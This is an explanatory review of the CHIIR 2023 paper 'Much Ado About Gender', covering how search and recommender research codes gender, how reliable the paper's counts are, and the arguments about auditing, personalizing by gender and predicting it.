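# "Much Ado About Gender": how search and recommendation research uses gender, and how its critics say it should

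## What does the paper ask, and what background does it need?

Search engines and recommender systems, which researchers call information access systems, help people find web pages, books, songs, products and jobs. Much work on these systems involves gender. A research team may report how many women and men took part in its experiment, a shop may use a customer's gender to decide what to show, and an auditor may check whether a music service plays women less often than men. *Much Ado About Gender*, by Christine Pinney, Amifa Raj, Alex Hanna and Michael Ekstrand, reviews this practice and recommends changes. The authors presented it in March 2023 at CHIIR, an academic conference on how people search for and use information. They found 73 papers published from 2017 to 2021 with a gender variable, meaning a data field for gender. Of those, 62 sorted gender into two values without acknowledging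 that anyone might fall outside them.

"Much Ado About Gender" asks three questions. When should researchers and companies use gender, and when is it inappropriate, unhelpful or harmful to do so? Where using it is appropriate, how should they define it and turn it into data? Where should the data come from, and which ways of getting it should they avoid? Counting published papers can show how common a practice is, but not whether it is justified. For that, the paper uses arguments from gender studies and from earlier criticism in neighbouring fields of computing.

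Recommender systems have long used gender. Elaine Rich described one of the earliest, Grundy, in 1979. It took account of a user's gender and began with recommendations that relied on gender stereotypes, which the user could then correct in conversation. Thirty years later, a well-known article on recommendation methods illustrated its technique by placing films on a scale from "geared toward females" to "geared toward males". Pinney and colleagues found that the field had rarely discussed when or why it should use gender, although researchers in human-computer interaction and language processing had already begun to ask these questions.

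Pinney, the lead author, read and classified the papers. Hanna, a sociologist who studies technology, race and gender, and Ekstrand, a senior computer scientist who works on information access, guided the design of the classification scheme. All four met weekly to settle unclear cases, which is the only work on the review that the paper attributes to Raj. Raj's research was close to the topic, though. Boise State University's profile *Dr. Amifa Raj* lists work on measures of fair ranking and on children's exposure to gender stereotypes through search and recommendations, and a 2023 doctorate supervised by Ekstrand.

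In early 2023 Pinney, Raj and Ekstrand belonged to the same research team at Boise State University in Idaho. Ekstrand moved to Drexel University that year, according to Drexel's profile *Michael Ekstrand*. Hanna was and still is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and now also lectures at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Truthout's profile *Alex Hanna*. "Much Ado About Gender" reviews Ekstrand's own 2018 study of author gender in book recommendation, and classes it with the papers that admitted the limits of a two-value gender variable but used one anyway.

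### How the systems work, and whose gender is at issue

Suppose a teacher preparing a lesson types "nurse" into an image search. The search engine has already collected pictures together with the text around them and built an index, a kind of lookup table from words to pictures. It retrieves the pictures filed under "nurse", scores each by how well it matches the request, and shows the highest scores first. The teacher is the user, the photographers are the providers (the people who made the items), and the nurses in the photographs are the subjects. If nearly all the nurses on the first page are women, the complaint is about the gender of the subjects, not the gender of the teacher.

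A recommender system makes suggestions without a typed request. A music app, for example, keeps a record of what each listener has played. In a method called collaborative filtering, it finds other listeners with overlapping records and suggests songs that they have played and this listener has not. Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020) explain in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* that streaming services combine this method with facts about the music, such as tempo and genre, and with the choices of human editors. Here the listener is the user and the musicians are the providers.

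Pinney and colleagues use the word "referent" for whoever or whatever a study attributes gender to. Referents include users, providers, subjects and annotators, who label data for researchers. The category of subjects is loose, covering people in pictures but also song lyrics and clothing sold as men's or women's.

### What the authors mean by gender

As Pinney and colleagues use the terms, sex typically refers to biological characteristics, and gender refers to how people perceive themselves and how society sees them. Gender identity is a person's internal understanding of their gender, and gender expression is how they present it and want the world to see it. Perceived gender expression is how other people interpret that presentation, and they can get it wrong. Identity and expression may or may not fit the categories of man and woman.

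Pinney and colleagues also hold that sex and gender are entangled, and that scientists, policymakers and technologists socially construct sex itself. Such claims usually mean that bodies differ, but people decide which differences define a category and where its boundary lies. The paper states this view in one sentence and relies on other scholars for it, including the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling. A reader who rejects it can still follow nearly all of the rest of the paper, which deals with gender as computer systems record it.

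The distinction between gender identity and gender expression matters much more, but "Much Ado About Gender" could not separate the two because the computer science papers it reviews used them almost interchangeably. A "gender" column in one of those studies might record the gender people reported for themselves or the gender someone else inferred from their appearance.

The invented example of a singer, Robin Hale, shows how much these can differ. Robin is non-binary, which here means identifying as neither a man nor a woman, and a streaming service wants to fill in the gender field on Robin's page.

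The service could ask Robin's gender, a method called self-identification. If the form offers "non-binary", Robin chooses it and the record matches Robin's gender identity. If the form offers only "male" and "female", Robin has to give a false answer or none. Pinney and colleagues consider self-identification the most ethical method, but point out that a two-option form can still lead to misgendering, which means attributing to someone a gender that is not theirs.

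The service could instead pay someone to label its artists, which is called annotation. A careful annotator might find an interview in which Robin discusses being non-binary, but a hurried one might see long hair on an album cover and enter "female", which records perceived expression at best.

The service could instead use software to infer Robin's gender. A program might find that most people called Robin in Robin's country are men, and enter "male". One of the reviewed studies used such a tool to guess the gender of travel reviewers from their usernames and countries of origin. Other studies inferred gender from faces, voices or behaviour. Robin could therefore appear in three datasets under three different genders, and unless the researchers documented their method, nobody using the data later could tell why.

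### A meal chosen from a face

Before their review begins, Pinney and colleagues describe two real uses of gender, one they dislike and one they mostly approve of.

The one they dislike is a KFC restaurant in Beijing's Financial Street area, which the chain opened with Baidu, the company behind China's largest search engine, on 23 December 2016. According to *KFC launches first AI-enabled outlet in Beijing* (Zhu, 2016), a machine took customers' pictures, estimated their sex, age, mood and other features, recommended a meal and completed the order. It could also recognize returning customers' faces, bring up what they had bought before and speed up the next order.

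In its press release, Baidu said the machine would, for example, offer a man in his early twenties a crispy chicken hamburger, roasted chicken wings and a Coke, and a woman in her fifties porridge and soybean milk for breakfast. When a reporter from *The Guardian* tried the machine, it classified the reporter as a woman in her thirties and suggested a chicken hamburger meal.

Pinney and colleagues say the system was in 300 Beijing stores, which appears to be a mistake. According to PYMNTS's *KFC, Baidu Team Up On Facial Recognition*, only one restaurant had the face-reading technology. General reported in *Futuristic KFC in China Can Predict Orders By Scanning the Customer's Face* that 300 other KFC outlets in the city had augmented-reality games played through table stickers. KFC said it planned to expand such services across the country. The error overstates how widely the system was used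 at launch but does not affect the paper's objections to it.

The authors object first that the machine could only work from gender expression, since a camera can't detect how people understand themselves. Its designers also assumed that gender should matter when recommending lunch, but the authors see no obvious link between the inferred features and the meals, and call the recommendations spurious. Finally, they worry that the restaurant gave Baidu a new way to collect large numbers of facial images and purchasing patterns, which the company could make money from elsewhere.

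It is hard to say how much gender affected the recommendations. The two customers in the press release differ in age as well as gender, and one of the meals is a breakfast, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. The reporter, classified as a woman, got roughly what the young man would have got. Without sales figures or a controlled test, we can reasonably suspect that the recommendations are "spurious", but we can't establish it. The feature for returning customers uses a record of what they ordered, which is a more direct guide to taste than a guess about their gender. This supports the doubts that "Much Ado About Gender" raises about using gender. But the machine could retrieve that record only by recognizing the customer's face, which raises the most serious privacy problem.

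### Counting women in recommended music

The example that "Much Ado About Gender" approves of is a study of Spotify by Avriel Epps-Darling of Harvard University, who did the research while at Spotify, and two colleagues who worked for the company. The three wanted to know whether recommendations gave female artists a smaller share of listening than people's own choices did.

They took 30 days of streams starting in early April 2020, counting any track played for at least 30 seconds. They separated "programmed" streams, which came from playlists made by editors or algorithms, from "organic" ones, which listeners started themselves by searching or opening their own library. Women and mixed-gender groups accounted for 23.55% of programmed streams and 21.75% of organic ones. The programmed share was 1.8 percentage points higher, but both were low. The shares also varied by genre. About 95% of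 rap and hip-hop streams went to male-only acts, whereas about 40% of pop streams involved at least one woman. They warn that popular genres such as pop may skew their totals, so part of the small gap between programmed and organic streams could reflect which genres the playlists favoured.

A separate analysis covered 200,000 paying users in the United States over 28 days in 2018. People whose recommended playlists had a larger share of music by women also chose more music by women themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and favourite genre. The association was stronger among men than women, and among listeners under 30 than those over 45. The full statistical model accounted for about 37% of the variation between listeners.

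Pinney and colleagues summarize this by writing that recommending more female artists correlated with increases in later listening to women. That is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Epps-Darling and colleagues refer to "future" listening, but the variables they define for both kinds of stream cover a 28-day period, and the model compares different listeners rather than following the same listener over time. Since recommenders learn from what people play, someone who already liked female singers would get more of them in their playlists, which would produce the same correlation. Epps-Darling and colleagues say that their results are not causal.

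The results also don't show that recommendation algorithms in general favour women. Spotify's programmed streams included playlists by human editors, and researchers reported in The Conversation's *Music recommendation algorithms exclude female artists but we can change that* that a widely used algorithm was more likely to pick music by men.

The Spotify study used gender data from three sources. Listeners stated their own gender when they signed up, and 0.06% of the sample, about 120 people, identified as non-binary. For the artists in the month of streams, the team used commercial data that covered about 86% of streams and put non-binary artists in the same category as artists of unknown gender. The main comparison therefore leaves out Robin Hale. To see how many women there were at each level of popularity, the team had professional curators label a further sample of 1,330 artists by hand,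 this time with a non-binary category. Epps-Darling and colleagues judged it impossible to ask every artist on the service, some of whom are dead, and acknowledge that labelling people without asking them causes errors.

Pinney and colleagues accept the study despite such flaws because it used gender to check whether a service gives women a fair share of attention. They think it crucial that information access systems work well for people of all genders, and this check requires some record of which artists are women. A wrong label barely changes the totals in an audit of this size, whereas in the restaurant it could change what the machine offered the person in front of it.

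The two cases differ in too many ways, though, to show which difference matters most. KFC's machine guessed gender from faces, applied the guess to individual customers and gathered sensitive data. A restaurant app that asked customers their gender and then suggested porridge to women would avoid the guessing and the photographs. "Much Ado About Gender" would still object to the app, because it advises against personalizing by gender as well as predicting it.

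## What did the review find, and how reliable are its numbers?

### From 801 papers to 73

Pinney and colleagues collected their papers from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They searched one journal, *Transactions on Information Systems* (TOIS), and four conferences: SIGIR, which covers search engines; RecSys, which covers recommender systems; UMAP, which covers systems that adapt to their users; and CHIIR, where they later presented this review. They looked for papers from 2017 to 2021 that contained "sex", "gender", "male", "female", "men" or "women", although their notes mention a few from early 2022.

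The search produced 801 papers. The authors excluded 203, which they describe as workshop summaries with too little peer review. The excluded group may also have included doctoral proposals and industry talks, because Pinney, Hanna and Ekstrand write in *Codebook for "Much Ado About Gender"* that they "probably don't care about" anything except regular papers, short papers and late-breaking results.

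The codebook is a set of written rules for classifying papers. Pinney used it to record whether each of the remaining 598 papers had a gender variable and, if so, whose gender it described, what values it could take, where the data came from and what the researchers wanted it for. A paper could get one of four labels for the gender variable, which Pinney explains further in *Coding Methodology for "Much Ado About Gender"*:

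- "Yes" meant that the researchers used gender in their study and discussed it in its own right. Ferraro and colleagues, for example, measured gender imbalance among the artists in music recommendations.
- "No" meant that gender came up but played no further part. The word might occur only in a citation, or in a note that 12 women and 8 men took part in an experiment.
- "Applied" meant that the authors suggested their method could work with gender but did not try it. Pinney also used this label for systems that took in gender bundled with other fields. An example would be a shopping site that feeds a customer's age, gender and city into a model, if its designers never discuss gender separately.
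- "N/A" meant that the paper had no study or model, as with an opinion piece.

Pinney labelled 73 papers "yes", 442 "no" and 57 "applied".

A study marked "no" may therefore still have had gender data. If researchers asked participants for their gender but reported only the totals, Pinney counted the paper among the 442. The 73 are papers that visibly used gender for more than reporting totals.

The "applied" papers also make the 73 an underestimate of how often systems use gender. If all 57 had fed gender into a model, the count would rise from 73 to 130, or from 12% to 22% of the papers coded. Some of the 57 only suggested that gender could be used, which would put the true figure between the two. But it may be even higher, because Pinney labelled some papers "no" when they listed gender in a user profile without discussing it. Pinney admits that those papers differed from the "applied"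 ones with bundled fields largely in wording.

The published paper makes this boundary harder to follow. As an example of gender-based personalization, Pinney and colleagues give a recommender that takes gender as one of several demographic inputs. Under Pinney's coding notes, the same recommender would be labeled "applied" unless its designers discussed gender individually. Two identical systems could therefore get different labels if only one system's designers discussed gender that way.

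Pinney coded all 598 papers alone. In many reviews, a second person independently codes some of the same papers, and the reviewers report how often the two agree beyond chance. Pinney and colleagues could not report this. Chance matters here because Pinney labeled about three-quarters of the papers "no", so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would still agree on about 57% of papers. The team could use its weekly meetings to settle cases that Pinney found unclear, but not to correct cases that Pinney misread without noticing.

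The coding was also quick. Pinney searched each paper for the keywords, looked at where they occurred and read further only if gender seemed to matter. Pinney could easily have coded a paper as "no" if its only mention of gender was a field in a table, which would again make the 73 too low.

### What the 73 papers did

| What Pinney recorded | Number of papers, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Main referent | Users 52, subjects 15, providers 5, annotators 1 |
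| Source of gender data | Self-identification 53, annotation 16, inference 7 |
| Binary encoding with no acknowledgement of other genders | 62 |
| Most common goals | User study or survey 31, personalization 21, audit 20, gender prediction 7 |
| Concerned with bias or fairness | 24 |

A paper could have more than one source or goal, so those rows need not add up to 73. Another 11 labels cover six rarer goals, including hiding users' gender from software that tracks their behaviour (three papers) and matching patients to clinical trials (two).

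Six of the papers outside the 62 added categories such as "unisex" or "mixed gender". Four others acknowledged that two values were inadequate but used them anyway, which brings the number of papers with binary encoding to at least 66. Pinney and colleagues conclude that none of the 73 affirmed non-binary identities. They do not count labels such as "unisex" or "other", because a label for things without a gender, or for everyone left over, does not recognize anyone's identity. Counting "other" could change the conclusion for only a handful of papers.

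The finding applies only to the five venues the review searched. The Spotify study, which did have a non-binary category, appeared at a music conference that was not one of them.

Only seven of the 73 papers inferred people's gender, although the restaurant example in "Much Ado About Gender" could suggest that guessing is the field's main fault. Binary encoding was far more common. Most of the papers, 53, used self-identified gender, which is the review's preferred source. At most seven papers used more than two values, so at least 46 of those 53 must have recorded only two. Many people in Robin Hale's position may therefore have faced a two-option form.

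Pinney generally took the gender categories from what each paper stated, so the count measures which genders appeared in published analyses. Some of the forms may have offered more options. If a questionnaire had a "non-binary" option that none of its 20 participants chose, the researchers might have reported only women and men, and Pinney would then have recorded a binary variable. This could matter for the 31 user studies, many of which may have been small.

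"Much Ado About Gender" advises against using gender for personalization and favours using it in audits, but the personalization papers more often had a good source of data. Self-identification supplied the data for 19 of the 21 personalization papers and only 12 of the 20 audits. Three audits relied on inferred gender. A likely reason is that a company can ask its users for their gender when they sign up, whereas an auditor may need the gender of thousands of musicians or authors who never filled in a form.

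The 53 is partly an estimate, because many papers did not explain where their gender data came from and Pinney and colleagues had to work it out from context. When researchers had used a public dataset, the team sometimes assumed that the people in it had stated their own gender. Reusing such datasets also carries their binary gender labels from one study to the next. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) uses MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings, which labels all 6,040 users male (4,331) or female (1,709). The study's other dataset, from Yahoo!, labels 7,637 users in the same way. Researchers cannot recover a third category from either dataset, even if they want to include one in their analysis.

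Among papers with a gender variable, the clearest change over the five years was a rise in work on bias or fairness, from two papers in 2017 to eight of 15 in 2021. The proportion of papers with a gender variable stayed about the same from year to year, so researchers seem to have changed what they used gender for. But only two of the personalization papers discussed bias or fairness, and none of the prediction papers did.

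These numbers are small, but one or two coding mistakes would not erase an increase from two to eight. The increase also fits the steady growth in audits, which peaked in 2021. "Much Ado About Gender" treats the period as a snapshot and does not claim to measure a longer trend.

### Figures that do not add up

The three labels that Pinney and colleagues report, "yes", "no" and "applied", cover 572 of the 598 papers. The other 26 were probably labelled "N/A", which appears in both the codebook and the chart of results by year. But Pinney and colleagues never say how many papers got this label, and they define it in two ways. In the codebook it means a paper without a study or model, while in the chart's caption it means a paper that uses words such as "sexuality" without referring to biological sex.

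"Much Ado About Gender" also gives two figures for the number of papers that went beyond an unacknowledged binary: 11 in its results and 10 in its recommendations. The breakdown in the results, six papers with extra categories and four that acknowledged the problem, adds up to 10. Either the breakdown omits one paper, or that paper belongs with the 62 that did not go beyond the binary.

The source counts have a similar gap. If 68 papers used one source and five used two, there should be 78 source labels, but the published counts add up to 76. The missing two may belong to "synthetic", a further category in the codebook for artificially generated gender data. The goal counts are consistent. They add up to 90 labels, as expected from 57 papers with one goal, 15 with two and one with three.

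None of these gaps is large enough to affect the main conclusions. Pinney would have had to misclassify at least 26 of the 62 binary papers for them not to be a majority of the 73, even without counting the four papers that used two values with an apology. That many mistakes seems unlikely in such a simple classification, even for someone reading quickly.

The finding about self-identification is less secure. It would take 17 errors among the 53 papers to remove that majority, and "Much Ado About Gender" does not report how many of the 53 it classified by assumption. The classification is most reliable for the 27 user studies in the group, where researchers could have asked their participants, and more doubtful for papers that used public datasets.

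The figure of 73 is the least reliable number, because it depends on how Pinney distinguished "yes", "applied" and "no". Readers also can't convert it into a share of all research at these venues, since the search collected only papers containing one of the six words. The ranking of personalization above audits is also weak because they differ by only one paper, although the "applied" group probably contains more personalization than auditing.

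Other researchers can check much of this because *Much Ado About Gender (CHIIR 2023) Codebook and Data* (2023) includes the team's spreadsheet. They could trace the missing papers, or recode a sample and calculate the intercoder agreement figure that the original review lacks.

### Do other reviews find the same thing?

The closest comparison is a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Investigating Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Howorka, 2024), which examined how researchers who try to make recommender systems fairer define gender. In September 2023, Howorka searched the ACM library for papers containing all of the words "recommender", "bias", "mitigation", "gender" and "fairness", and got 80 results. Howorka dropped papers of ten pages or fewer and those that did not test ways of reducing bias, and kept only the newest paper where several shared authors. That left 24 papers, 18 of them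 from 2022 or 2023.

Howorka's figures are also inconsistent. The list of totals has 14 papers with a binary definition of gender, nine with no definition and two with a non-binary one, which makes 25. A percentage in the text implies 13 binary papers, while the table of individual papers has 14 binary, nine undefined and one non-binary, which makes 24. The most likely explanation is that Howorka counted one paper twice. In the table, two papers with binary data have a note that they proposed broader categories, but the list of totals mentions only one such paper. Howorka may have also counted the other as non-binary.

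Of the 15 papers that defined gender, 13 or 14 treated it as binary, depending on which version is right. This is close to the earlier result of at least 66 out of 73. The two collections are almost independent, since at most two of Howorka's papers came from the venues and years that Pinney covered. Howorka looked only at research on fairness, where one might expect authors to take more care over gender.

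One clear exception was a 2023 study of a system that recommends college subjects, in which Wang and colleagues let people choose "male", "female" or "non-binary", or decline to disclose their gender. Pinney and colleagues had found no paper that named a non-binary identity in this way. Howorka points out that the study included a survey, and questions how easily the practice could be applied in research that relies on existing datasets.

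Howorka's thesis cannot show whether "Much Ado About Gender" changed anything. Howorka collected papers only six months after Pinney and colleagues presented that paper, so researchers would have written most of them before they could have read it. There appears to be no comparable count of search or recommendation papers for 2025 or 2026. The subject has at least entered the field's reference works. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*, Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) devote a chapter to sex, gender and gender diversity and discuss how data and algorithms perpetuate the gender binary, but they don't measure whether the problem has shrunk.

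The pattern is much the same in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language. *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveyed nearly 200 articles on gender bias for both their stated definitions of gender and the ideas of gender their methods implied. Almost none used a model of gender that included non-binary people. More of the later articles acknowledged that gender is complicated, but very few acted on it. This matches the four papers in Pinney's set whose authors apologized for a binary variable and then used it.

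Part of the reason is technical. Many language programs represent words as points in a mathematical space, where it is convenient to treat gender as a line from masculine to feminine. The only place for non-binary people on that line is the middle, as if their gender were a blend of the other two.

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis covering 304 papers in the same field, also found that the majority treated gender as binary. The two surveys probably share many papers, so they are not fully independent evidence. They may also miss some inclusive work. According to *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), researchers usually discuss bias against people who are not cisgender (people whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth) as part of LGBTQ+ research, separately from "gender bias". A survey limited to work labelled "gender bias" would make language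 research as a whole seem more binary than it is.

Guessing gender is a more pressing issue in bibliometrics, the statistical study of academic publishing, because researchers often want to compare thousands of authors they have never met. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Convergence among Collaborating Scholars* (2026) describes a typical process. The researchers looked up authors' first names in existing lists, including one of American baby names, and then tried two online tools that guess gender from names. For authors they still couldn't classify, often people with East Asian or gender-neutral names, they searched the web for photographs and biographies. They admit that they found no suitable way to handle authors outside the male/female binary.

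*Data on gendering methods* (Lindelöw, 2026) collects passages in which bibliometrics researchers describe how they assign gender to authors. The dataset distinguishes between sources such as names, photographs, surveys and official registers, and records whether each article states that its classification is binary, mentions non-binary people or discusses ethics. It also marks articles that describe their method unclearly or not at all. Pinney's review had no such category, and Pinney had to infer a source when a paper did not state one. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the review's 53 cases of self-identification were documented and how many were assumed.

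## When should a system use gender, and do the authors' reasons hold?

Pinney and colleagues assess three of the goals they counted. They consider audits a relatively positive use of gender, and they advise against personalizing by gender or predicting it. They offer this as guidance rather than fixed rules.

### Audits and wrong labels

Pinney and colleagues favour audits because audits are meant to find gendered harm and usually publish only totals, which one wrong label barely changes, as in the Spotify study. They warn that an audit comparing only women with men may lead a company to make its system fairer for both while discrimination against non-binary people continues or gets worse. They also warn that an audit that infers gender may confirm only that the system works for people who look or behave as stereotypes predict.

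Inferred gender can also distort group averages. Suppose a music service has 900 male musicians and 100 female musicians, and plays each man 100 times a day and each woman 50 times. An auditor's software labels 95% of each group correctly. It will label 140 musicians as women, but 45 of them will be men, so the 140 will average about 66 plays a day. The auditor would report that women get about two-thirds as many plays as men, when they get half. The labeling errors consistently make the gap look smaller, so adding more musicians would not cancel them out.

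Wrong labels do more damage when a system acts on them. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested an algorithm that LinkedIn had used to make its lists of job candidates more representative. The algorithm guarantees each group a minimum number of places at every point in the list. If women are 10% of the candidates, at least one must appear in the top 10 and at least two in the top 20. But if software labels a highly rated man as a woman, he counts toward that minimum, and the algorithm need not move a woman up to meet it.

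The researchers ranked 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The source websites recorded people's self-reported gender with only two options. The researchers first gave the algorithm these gender labels, along with race labels based on how paid annotators perceived each person. Then they replaced the labels with guesses based on names or faces.

The chess rankings were much less fair with guessed labels than with the original ones, and one set of guesses made them less fair than no correction. The name-based tools had labelled some highly rated men as women, so actual women received less attention than in the uncorrected ranking. The equestrian rankings came closer to the fair result, although Asian men were still at a disadvantage with most of the tools. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use inferred demographic data in such algorithms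 unless it is extremely accurate.

It is unclear how much of the failure came from gender. The algorithm balanced combinations of race and gender, and three of the four sets of guesses used the same tool for gender, so the differences among those three came from race. Correcting unfairness, which the study tested, requires more accurate labels than measuring it. The favourable verdict on audits therefore still holds, but a company that uses inferred labels to find unfairness shouldn't use the same labels to fix it.

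Ghosh and colleagues prefer asking people directly, but they qualify this with the case of Airbnb, which deliberately uses perceived demographics to look for discrimination by hosts. It does so because hosts react to what they think a guest is.

### Personalization and the stereotype objection

Pinney and colleagues argue that gender-based personalization inherently depends on stereotypes about people's interests and abilities. The designer may supply these stereotypes, as in the early recommender Grundy, or software may derive new ones from data. But if every group average counts as a stereotype, the claim is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show whether the average helps the person who gets the recommendation.

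Pinney and colleagues argue that individual taste is a better guide than gender, and they quote the maxim "box products, not people" from the recommender researchers John Riedl and Joseph Konstan. Grundy knew little about its users, but a modern service may have years of someone's choices. If a woman has watched 20 thrillers, the service gains little from knowing that women on average prefer romances.

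This argument is weaker for new users because they have no history. Researchers call this the cold-start problem, and gender seems most likely to help here. Pinney and colleagues reply that an early guess can create the evidence that later seems to confirm it.

Suppose a film service has 1,000 new users of each gender and no data on what they like. Its designers assume that women like romances and men like thrillers, so the service shows each woman eight romances and two thrillers, and each man the reverse. In fact, everyone likes both genres equally, and users click on 20% of the films they are shown, whatever the genre.

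| Group | Romances shown | Clicks on romances | Thrillers shown | Clicks on thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Men | 2,000 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,600 |

Based on clicks alone, women seem to prefer romances to thrillers by four to one. If the service divides its next ten suggestions in the same ratio, it will again show eight romances and two thrillers, and the false pattern will continue indefinitely.

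The apparent preference disappears if we divide clicks by the number of times each film appeared, because the rate is 20% in every case. A service can do this if it records what it showed as well as what people clicked. But it can't calculate a rate for films it never showed to women, so it has to suggest some films that go against its assumptions. The correction also doesn't help if years of being shown romances have actually changed what someone likes.

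A first guess based on age, location or general popularity could create the same feedback problem as one based on gender. Pinney and colleagues present this problem as a risk that needs more study, and it is at least as strong a reason to correct for exposure as to leave gender out.

Some gender differences remain after the correction. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, used data from 284 people who had repeatedly picked one of four adult-education courses. Women chose a course on vegan Black Forest cherry cake 38% of the times they saw it, and men 9%. The researchers picked this course as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual, but it can't be due to women being shown the course more often. Gender therefore carried some information about taste, although even women passed over the course more often than they chose it.

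### Do users prefer gendered recommendations?

Krause and colleagues also tested whether people prefer recommendations with such differences removed. They recruited about 800 German speakers and analysed answers from 378 women and 384 men. Each participant made ten choices among courses. Half then received recommendations from a standard model and half from a "de-biased" one, which the researchers had adjusted to remove gender patterns.

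Women rated the standard recommendations higher for both quality and their own satisfaction. Men had no significant preference. Half the participants had read a short explanation of gender bias beforehand, but this made no significant difference. An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, with 200 college students, also found a preference for biased recommendations.

The standard model used the participants' ten choices and patterns in earlier users' choices, but not the participants' own gender, so these results do not support personalizing by gender. Its recommendations were gendered because women and men had tended to choose differently. The women who preferred it were therefore endorsing recommendations drawn from their own choices, the method Pinney and colleagues favour.

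The de-biased model needed gender data during training, when it estimated how much each course's appeal differed between women and men. The researchers then set that part of the calculation to zero. They also tried a version that kept gender as an input. It was significantly more biased than the standard model, but they tested it only on existing data, so no participant rated its recommendations.

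Even as a test of de-biasing, the experiment has an important gap. Women made up 74% of the people whose choices trained the models, so the standard model may have been better at predicting women's tastes. Krause and colleagues say they can't tell whether gender or being in the majority explains the result.

It is still unclear how much gender helps in recommending items to new users. Pinney and colleagues found that researchers tended to assume it was useful, or used it because others had. A proper test would give some new users the most popular items, others items chosen by gender, and others items chosen from their answers to a few questions, then compare how much each group liked what it got.

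The course experiment covers only the last of these. Participants ranked ten courses, five that the model predicted they would like and five that it predicted they would like least. On average, 3.6 to 3.8 of the predicted favourites ended up in a participant's own top five, compared with 2.5 by chance. A service that can ask users for ten quick choices therefore has a workable alternative to gender. Krause and colleagues did not measure how well gender alone would have done, so the experiment does not show whether the alternative is better.

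### Predicting gender

The advice against predicting gender draws mainly on research about software that identifies it from photographs and video. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined how researchers who build or use such software understand gender, and what the software could mean for transgender people. According to Pinney and colleagues' summary of later work, Scheuerman and colleagues found that these systems perform worse on transgender and gender non-conforming people and cannot recognize non-binary people at all. Hamidi and colleagues reported that transgender people felt harmed when a system assigned them a gender without asking. More accurate software would make fewer errors, but it would still assign people a gender without asking them.

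Pinney and colleagues extend these objections to predictions of gender from behaviour, such as comments on news articles or records of where people go. They write that such data "bear no relationship to gender" and that the predictions will most likely misrepresent transgender and gender non-conforming people. Later evidence supports their concern but suggests that both statements are too strong.

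Film preferences, for instance, are statistically related to gender. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* surveyed 630 people, nearly half of them students, about how much they liked 21 genres. Among people with otherwise similar tastes, those who liked action films a lot had 5.4 times the odds of being men compared with those who did not like them at all. People who strongly liked romance, drama, family films or animation were more likely to be women. Adding these patterns to two collections of film ratings helped the researchers' software guess users' gender better than it had from the ratings alone.

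They describe this as a privacy attack. An advertiser, insurer or criminal with access to someone's ratings could infer a gender that the person had chosen not to disclose. This risk grows as the predictions become more accurate, so the link between ratings and gender strengthens the case against making such predictions, even though it weakens one of Pinney and colleagues' objections. A service can also treat women and men differently without a gender field, because their ratings already carry much of the same information.

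The best test of the errors is a survey of users of X, a social network that assigns a gender to users who haven't given one, based on their profile and activity. In *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,523 users in November 2023. They asked those who had not given X a gender to look up the one in their account settings and report whether it was right. The error rates come from the roughly 720 people who did so.

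X was wrong for 47 of 367 women (13%) and 25 of 355 men (7%). When people who identified outside the two categories were excluded, the error rates fell to 8% and 4%, and the difference between them was smaller. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for sexual orientation and gender expression.

The gap is much larger and more certain for people whom the researchers class as non-cisgender. X was wrong about 34 of these 86 users, or 40%, compared with about 6% of cisgender users. (The article prints 52 errors among 637 cisgender users, which would be 8%, but 38 fits both its percentages and the total of 72 errors.) X therefore misgendered non-cisgender users more than six times as often. This is a serious inequality, but it falls short of "most likely", because a majority of non-cisgender users said that X had got their gender right.

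The survey also supports the objection to assigning gender without asking. Among respondents with an opinion, about three-quarters disagreed that the network should assume their gender. Only 72 people had reported a wrong label, so most objectors were not objecting to a mistake about themselves. Those who had been misgendered, however, objected more strongly. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues describe correctly labelled users as mostly indifferent, which is hard to reconcile with such widespread disagreement.

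### Clothes, clinical trials and searches

The stereotype argument applies to films and music, where a system predicts users' tastes. Pinney and colleagues also reviewed some uses of gender that don't involve predicting taste, but they don't say how their advice applies to those uses.

In clothing, for example, a men's medium and a women's medium have different cuts, so a system that predicts sizes needs to know which kind a garment is, but it doesn't necessarily need the shopper's gender. Body measurements, or the sizes a shopper has kept and returned, are more directly related to fit, and they also work for a woman buying a men's jacket. One reviewed paper instead used a model that learned hidden features of shoppers, including gender, to make up for sparse purchase data. The objections to predicting gender apply directly to that approach.

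The use of gender is harder to judge in searches for clinical trials. One of the reviewed medical search engines used a gender field to filter out trials a patient was not eligible for. The trial's organizers set that condition, and a search engine that ignored it would waste the patient's time. But the medically relevant fact may be the patient's anatomy. If a trial for ovarian cancer lists its patients as "female", a simple filter could hide it from a transgender man who has ovaries. Recording the relevant organ or diagnosis might solve this, but leaving gender out would not.

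People also put gender into searches themselves. In *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation*, Raj, Mitra and colleagues (2023) studied Bing search records where users had added a gender to an earlier search, for example changing "olympic 2021 soccer results" to ask for women's soccer. The change typically gave users better access to the results they eventually chose. It corrected a gender imbalance in the original results page in some cases and reinforced it in others.

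Two of the researchers, Raj and Ekstrand, also wrote "Much Ado About Gender", and the two papers are compatible. A person who searches for women's soccer has specified the players' gender, but the search doesn't reliably indicate the searcher's own gender. Following the request is ordinary search, and a system that ignored the word "women's" to avoid using gender would give worse results. Dating apps that ask users which genders they want to meet are similar, because the users state the preference themselves.

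### Chatbots that infer gender
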